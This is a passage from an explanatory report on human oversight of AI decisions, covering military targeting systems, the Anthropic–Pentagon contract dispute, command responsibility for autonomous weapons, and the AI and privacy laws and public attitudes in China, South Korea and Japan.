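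Delay can also lead to deaths. If the enemy is firing rockets from beside the warehouse, an hour of checking gives them another hour to hit her troops. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what their system had classified as an incoming missile. They fired, and hit a British Tornado jet, killing both people aboard. British investigators faulted the system's classification and the missile crew's training, which had not prepared them well for false alarms.

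The same commander might instead send an autonomous weapon over empty desert for two hours, set to attack only air-defence radars. She would approve the mission once and never see the target, so a rule that only counted human approvals would rank it below the warehouse strike. Yet she may know more about the likely consequences than she did when she approved the warehouse strike in 20 seconds, because radars are hard to confuse with homes and few civilians are nearby.

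### What armies have confirmed about AI targeting

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told the outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They put the error rate at about 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

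The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. In both accounts, Lavender was a real system that helped analysts handle intelligence about people. The 20-second figure and the error rate come from anonymous testimony, although several officers gave similar accounts.

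Sputnik repeats press reports that US planners used the Maven Smart System, which included the AI model Claude, to select targets in Iran. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in the war. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not say how long those people had for each target or what they could check, which matter more than the signature in the warehouse example.

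### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and the two sides spent the next weeks arguing about those two exceptions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for illegal surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected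 to a company dictating how it made operational decisions.

If neither side wanted such weapons yet, the dispute was about who should decide. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should set military policy. But "any lawful use" offers little protection against autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits those that pass its tests and reviews. Anthropic's contract was therefore stricter than government policy.

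On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Its published terms ruled out directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. The directive requires "appropriate" judgment but doesn't specify how much, so it's hard to say what that clause would prevent.

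Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two separate laws. Neither court was deciding how much autonomy a weapon may have. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, so the legal position may have changed since April.

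A supplier's refusal can delay a particular use, but the military can turn to another supplier. Contract terms are also a weak safeguard because the people at risk from a weapon can't enforce them.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Military law holds people responsible in several ways. A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it herself. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she can also be guilty because of what her subordinates did. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets out the main conditions for military commanders:

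- she had effective command and control over the people who committed the crime
- she knew about it, or should have known in the circumstances
- she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the International Criminal Court, but customary international law includes a similar doctrine of command responsibility that binds them. The doctrine resembles the British duty on senior bankers to take reasonable steps, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime.

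That condition causes difficulty with autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it may be unfair to blame anyone when such a weapon chooses an unlawful target. The programmer couldn't foresee the particular attack, the commander didn't choose it, and nobody can punish a machine. Command responsibility doesn't fill this "responsibility gap" because a weapon can't form a criminal intention, so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent. ThePrint quotes In den Bosch as noting that some states want new rules because the laws of war place duties on states and individuals, not machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability requires meaningful human control.

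Defenders of existing law reply that a weapon is not a subordinate. A commander who launches one knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians is directly responsible for an indiscriminate attack, just as if she had fired unguided rockets into a town. This argument works well for reckless use, but it doesn't cover a commander who reasonably trusted the tests and whose weapon then made a mistake nobody had predicted.

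Ordinary weapons leave a similar gap in criminal responsibility. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. People had approved every stage of the attack, but the crew had taken off without a full briefing and misidentified the building. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had known they were attacking a hospital.

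The gap therefore exists without autonomous weapons, but they could widen it. In Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew why they chose that building. If a weapon had chosen it, the commander could blame the tests, the testers could blame the conditions they had been given, and the manufacturer could blame the way the commander used the weapon. An army under pressure to name someone responsible might then blame the last officer to touch the controls, who would become what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

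Armed forces could narrow the gap by holding the officials who approve a weapon accountable for inadequate testing. Directive 3000.09 already identifies those officials by post, but it doesn't set a penalty for approving an unreliable weapon. An investigator would also need a record of what the commander saw and how long she had to decide. The state can pay compensation without proof that anyone committed a crime, and the United States paid families after Kunduz. Those payments were voluntary, and the families had no realistic way to demand more in court.

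## Laws and public attitudes in China, South Korea and Japan

South Korea's main AI law requires companies to arrange human supervision of AI in civilian uses such as hiring and lending. Like the EU's law, it exempts systems used only for defence. China lets people refuse decisions made by software alone, while Japan relies mostly on guidance. Surveys only weakly support the common explanation that such differences come from culture, meaning how people in each country feel about technology, authority and risk.

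### China's right to refuse

The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) took effect in November 2021. Article 24 applies when an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests. The person can ask the organisation to explain the decision and can refuse one made "only through automated decision making".

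If a lending app in Shanghai automatically turns down a shop owner, Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law leaves it to her to object, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR would forbid the refusal unless an exception applied. Once she objects, she has one advantage over a European applicant, because Article 24 has no exceptions for contracts or consent. But it doesn't require the lender to have a qualified person reconsider her application, and it doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. A clerk who confirmed the score without reading her file might satisfy it, unless a Chinese court was as strict as the Amsterdam judges were about Uber's reviewers.

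The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. The maximum fine is RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, according to PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator. People can also sue an organisation that rejects their request. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over RMB 8 billion, partly under this law, for how it collected and handled data. There appears to be no comparable penalty for ignoring someone who refused an automated decision.

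### AI in Chinese courtrooms

The *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by China's Supreme People's Court, bars AI from deciding cases in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI results only for reference and may stop using AI at any time. Whoever makes the decision remains accountable for it.

The same document encourages courts to use AI to review evidence, draft legal documents and warn of rulings that depart from the usual standards. Such warnings could weaken the rule, because a judge with a good reason for an unusual sentence may still find it safer to conform if a system flags it to her superiors.

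Time savings are also hard to interpret. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that courts in Hainan province have produced judgments in half the time since adopting a drafting system. Judges may be spending less time typing or less time thinking about each case. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer cited in Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), wants judges to read case details themselves rather than rely solely on AI summaries.

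The opinions are court policy and set no penalty. China's courts supervise their own judges. Since reforms in 2015, judges have been responsible for life for the quality of their rulings. There seems to be no public case of a court disciplining a judge for deferring to AI.

China's Supreme People's Court released its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026 (Lv, 2026, *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). According to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, people who use AI to prepare court filings must disclose this and check the laws and cases it cites, and they remain responsible for the result. Anyone who uses AI to fabricate evidence may be fined or detained.

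### South Korea's named supervisors

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties on decisions about people cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. These areas include medical devices, public services, school assessment, hiring and loans, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

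A company that provides such a system must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users and ensure that people supervise it. It must keep records of these measures for five years. It must also publish the supervisors' names and contact details, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

Publishing the supervisor's name gives the public someone to contact. But the duty, as Shin & Kim describe it, doesn't specify how much time, training or authority the supervisor needs. If her employer gives her none of these, people can mainly use the published name to assign blame.

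Who has to supervise what is also uncertain. Sangchul Park, a law professor in Seoul, explains in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the Act puts all "AI business operators" in one category, whereas the EU separates providers from deployers. The science ministry then interpreted many deployers as "users", whom the Act protects. If an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, the developer would owe duties to the employer, and the applicant would have little protection. The only provision Park finds that protects people in the applicant's position is the impact assessment, which Shin & Kim describe as optional.

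A developer can build an override button but can't make sure that an employer's managers read the applications of low-scoring candidates, which is a serious weakness in a supervision duty.

A lender that builds its own AI might fall outside the Act. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that such a lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty even to tell applicants about the system. Kim (2026) reports in ZDNet Korea that Kang wasn't endorsing this reading but wanted the government to rule it out. Kang also thought that having an employee make the final decision doesn't settle whether a system is high-impact, because that still depends on how much the system's score influenced the employee. Colorado's attorney general dealt with the same problem by presuming that the score had influenced the employee.

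Korean borrowers have some protection under the country's privacy law. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or ask for an explanation, with exceptions similar to the GDPR's. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces these rights.

### Fines on hold

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the AI Basic Act. If a company neglects human supervision, the ministry can order it to correct the problem and fine it if it ignores the order. Park puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about $20,000). The EU's maximum for deployers, €15 million or more, is several hundred times higher.

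The ministry has put even these fines on hold, promising a grace period of at least a year during which it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. According to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, the ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". There is no sign that it has fined anyone under the Act.

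The grace period is due to end in January 2027. According to the Electronic Times (2026), a Korean newspaper, employers want it extended because the detailed criteria for high-impact AI are still not final. In a survey presented to parliament in January 2026, only 2% of 101 startups had a compliance plan and were preparing to follow it.

In a press release on its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had focused on promoting AI rather than regulating it. The rules may change again because, as Kim reported, the president's AI strategy council decided in November to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones.

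### Japan's reliance on guidance

Japan passed its AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Park describes the law as a "soft law" approach that fosters AI through government guidance and cooperation, without penalties. Companies are supposed to try to use AI and to cooperate with government policy. The government must issue guidelines, and it can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved.

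The law doesn't require a person to review decisions. The closest thing to a general oversight rule is in the government's AI guidelines for business, first issued in 2024. In them, the government asks companies to consider using human judgment at suitable points, instead of letting AI decide alone, to prevent unfair results. A bank that considered this and decided against it would still have followed the guidelines.

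In Japan, a headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates AI policy. The country's AI law does not provide for fines. In January 2026 the government asked the social media company X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. It could make the request publicly, but the AI law gave it no penalty to impose if X refused.

Older laws fill some of the gaps. In 2018 Japan's health ministry told doctors that they remain responsible for the final diagnosis when they use AI. But the country's privacy law has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 24 of the Chinese law, so a loan applicant, for example, has no general right to have a person consider her case.

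### How people feel about AI

If public attitudes explained these laws, people in countries with strict rules would worry more about AI or trust it less. The largest recent study of trust in AI, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. It asked how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

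An earlier survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, conducted in 2022, covered 17,193 people in 17 countries, including all six compared here. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries, not including China. It asked a different question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

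| Country | Willing to trust AI (Queensland and KPMG, 2022) | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | General rules on human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | Not surveyed | Right to refuse automated decisions |
| South Korea | 31% | 16% | Supervision duty, with fines on hold, and a right to refuse |
| Japan | 23% | 28% | Guidance |
| United States | 40% | 50% | None at federal level, though some states have rules |
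| United Kingdom | 34% | 39% | Human intervention on request |
| Germany | 35% | 29% | EU limits on automated decisions, with AI Act duties from December 2027 |

Neither public trust in AI nor concern about it predicts the rules well. Japanese people trusted AI least, yet their government chose the softest law. South Koreans were the least concerned of all 25 nationalities in Pew's survey, and their parliament passed one of the first general AI laws in the world. Americans were among the most concerned, but Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI decisions.

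Low trust in AI also did not always come with worry about it. South Koreans were not very willing to trust AI, but few were mainly worried about it. Someone may decline to rely on a chatbot's answers without feeling threatened by chatbots. In a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos, only 23% of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, compared with about two thirds in Britain. Japan's low trust may therefore come more from unfamiliarity than from fear.

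In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. Yet Chinese law gives people a right to refuse automated decisions, while US federal law does not.

Demand for regulation is more uniform. In the 2025 Melbourne study, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. If most people in most countries want rules, public demand can't explain why only some governments pass binding ones.

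### Which decisions people want humans to make

General survey questions about AI are a poor measure of attitudes to human oversight, because people's views depend on what the AI would do. In a Pew survey of 11,004 Americans in December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% favoured it, while 41% opposed using AI to review applications and 28% favoured it. British job seekers interviewed in research commissioned by the ICO made a similar distinction.

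In 2025 Pew asked about 5,000 Americans how much of a role AI should play in various tasks. Nearly three quarters wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith, but 70% accepted at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims. Australia's Robodebt began as a search for overpayments, but support for such searches doesn't mean that people would accept what followed. Pew didn't ask who should decide whether a suspected person owed money.

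The Queensland study included direct questions about control over management decisions, and the most popular arrangement gave humans about three quarters of the say and AI one quarter. This is good evidence that people want human control at work, but it is hard to turn into a legal duty. A manager who overrules the software in every fourth case and one who reads every application could both claim to have three quarters of the say.

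Opposition to AI is stronger when it is used in weapons. An Ipsos survey in 26 countries in late 2018 found that 61% of people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. In South Korea 74% did, one of the highest figures in the survey. Two thirds of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half were worried about accountability. South Koreans can therefore be relaxed about AI in daily life but firmly against it in war, and a single score for national attitudes to AI would miss this difference.

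These surveys are also getting old. People who answered in 2018 or 2022 had seen much less capable AI systems, and their views may have changed with experience.

### Can a cultural score predict the law?

Researchers who explain laws by culture often use psychologist Geert Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, which is meant to measure a society's discomfort with ambiguity. Japan scores 92, South Korea 85, Germany 65, the United States 46, the United Kingdom 35 and China 30. Under a simple cultural theory, countries that score above 50 would have strict rules and the rest lenient ones.

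We can count Germany, South Korea and China as strict, because they have binding rules against leaving some decisions to software, and the other three countries as lenient. The index then gets four countries right and two, Japan and China, wrong. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 34% of the time. If we count China as lenient because it has no general AI law, the index gets five right, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Britain's classification is also debatable, since people there can demand human intervention. Six countries are too few to settle the question when so much depends on how we classify one or two of them.

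The index has other problems. Hofstede based it on surveys of IBM employees around 1970, and China's score is a later estimate. He also distinguished discomfort with ambiguity from fear of risk. Someone who dislikes ambiguity might want clear rules for AI, but might equally welcome software because it applies the same rule every time.

Attitudes to AI differ widely within countries, which national averages don't show. In the Melbourne study, people who were younger, university-educated or trained in AI trusted it more. The study recruited people through online panels, which tend to miss those who use technology least. Ipsos also surveys people online, and warns that its samples in some countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. This skew probably matters more in China than in Germany. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their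 government promotes.

Pew mostly uses random samples and telephone or face-to-face interviews, so its comparisons are more reliable. Its results for Japan and Germany, 28% and 29%, are still too close to tell apart. More than half of South Koreans chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". Some researchers have found that East Asians choose middle answers more often than Americans do, whatever the subject, so part of the gap may come from how people answer surveys.

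Question wording also affects survey results. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, while Ipsos found that 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly.

A stronger objection to the cultural explanation is that laws change much faster than cultures. Britain replaced its restriction on automated decisions with a more permissive rule in 2025, and Colorado's legislators rewrote their AI law in about two weeks. South Korea's ministry used its own rules to shift duties away from many deployers, without asking parliament to change the Act. British, Coloradan and Korean attitudes to uncertainty presumably did not change in the meantime.

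### Ministries, industry and scandals

Park explains the Korean law mainly in terms of institutions. The ministry's AI policy division grew out of a telecommunications regulator that had gradually extended its authority to the internet. A broad AI law gave the ministry power over a new technology before other ministries could claim it. The ministry also wanted to act quickly because the Korean public and media tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place. Civic groups and progressive legislators wanted protections like the EU's.

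Park isn't a neutral observer, since he advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021 and later led the drafting of proposed amendments. But the public record supports part of his account. The ministry's early bill included a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed the principle, and legislators eventually removed it. Koreans took both sides of this argument, so a single national attitude to risk can't explain it.

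Park thinks South Korea modelled its law on the EU's but made it milder, though ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law Not Brussels Progeny* disputes the resemblance. Article 24 of the Chinese law also has much in common with Article 22 of the GDPR. Governments with very different political systems can borrow the same idea and enforce it differently.

Japan's legal tradition helps explain why it chose guidance over fines for AI. Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal guidance, which companies often follow because they need the ministry's goodwill. The AI law may therefore be stronger than its lack of fines suggests. This tradition made guidance an easy choice, but Japan could have imposed binding rules with penalties, as it does for privacy and medical devices.

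Industrial policy helps explain why South Korea and Japan both regulate AI leniently, but it doesn't explain why South Korea passed binding duties when Japan, with similar ambitions, did not. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and Japan wants to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. South Korea also has successful technology companies to protect, which gave its government a reason to regulate less strictly than the EU. Park cites an estimate that Naver, a Korean company, had 63% of the domestic search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%.

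People who trust their government may accept guidance in place of enforceable rights, or they may be happy to give officials more power. The United States doesn't fit either explanation particularly well. In the Ipsos survey, Americans trusted their government to regulate AI less than any other nationality did, yet they have neither strong federal rules nor a system of guidance that most companies feel obliged to follow.

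Past scandals seem to influence what a law covers more than how much human review it requires. In China, a 2020 magazine investigation described how delivery apps set riders dangerously short deadlines, and customers complained that apps charged loyal users more. Regulators later told platforms to relax their deadlines, and Article 24 prohibits unreasonable price discrimination. In South Korea, Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* counts sexually explicit deepfakes, mostly of underage girls, among the harms behind the AI law. These deepfakes help explain why the law requires labels on AI-generated images, but not why it requires supervision of loan decisions.

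In a 2019 hiring scandal in Japan, the recruitment company Recruit Career admitted selling employers AI predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer, often without the students' proper consent. The privacy regulator reprimanded the company, and parliament tightened the rules on sharing data between companies but did not give job applicants a right to have a person review their applications.
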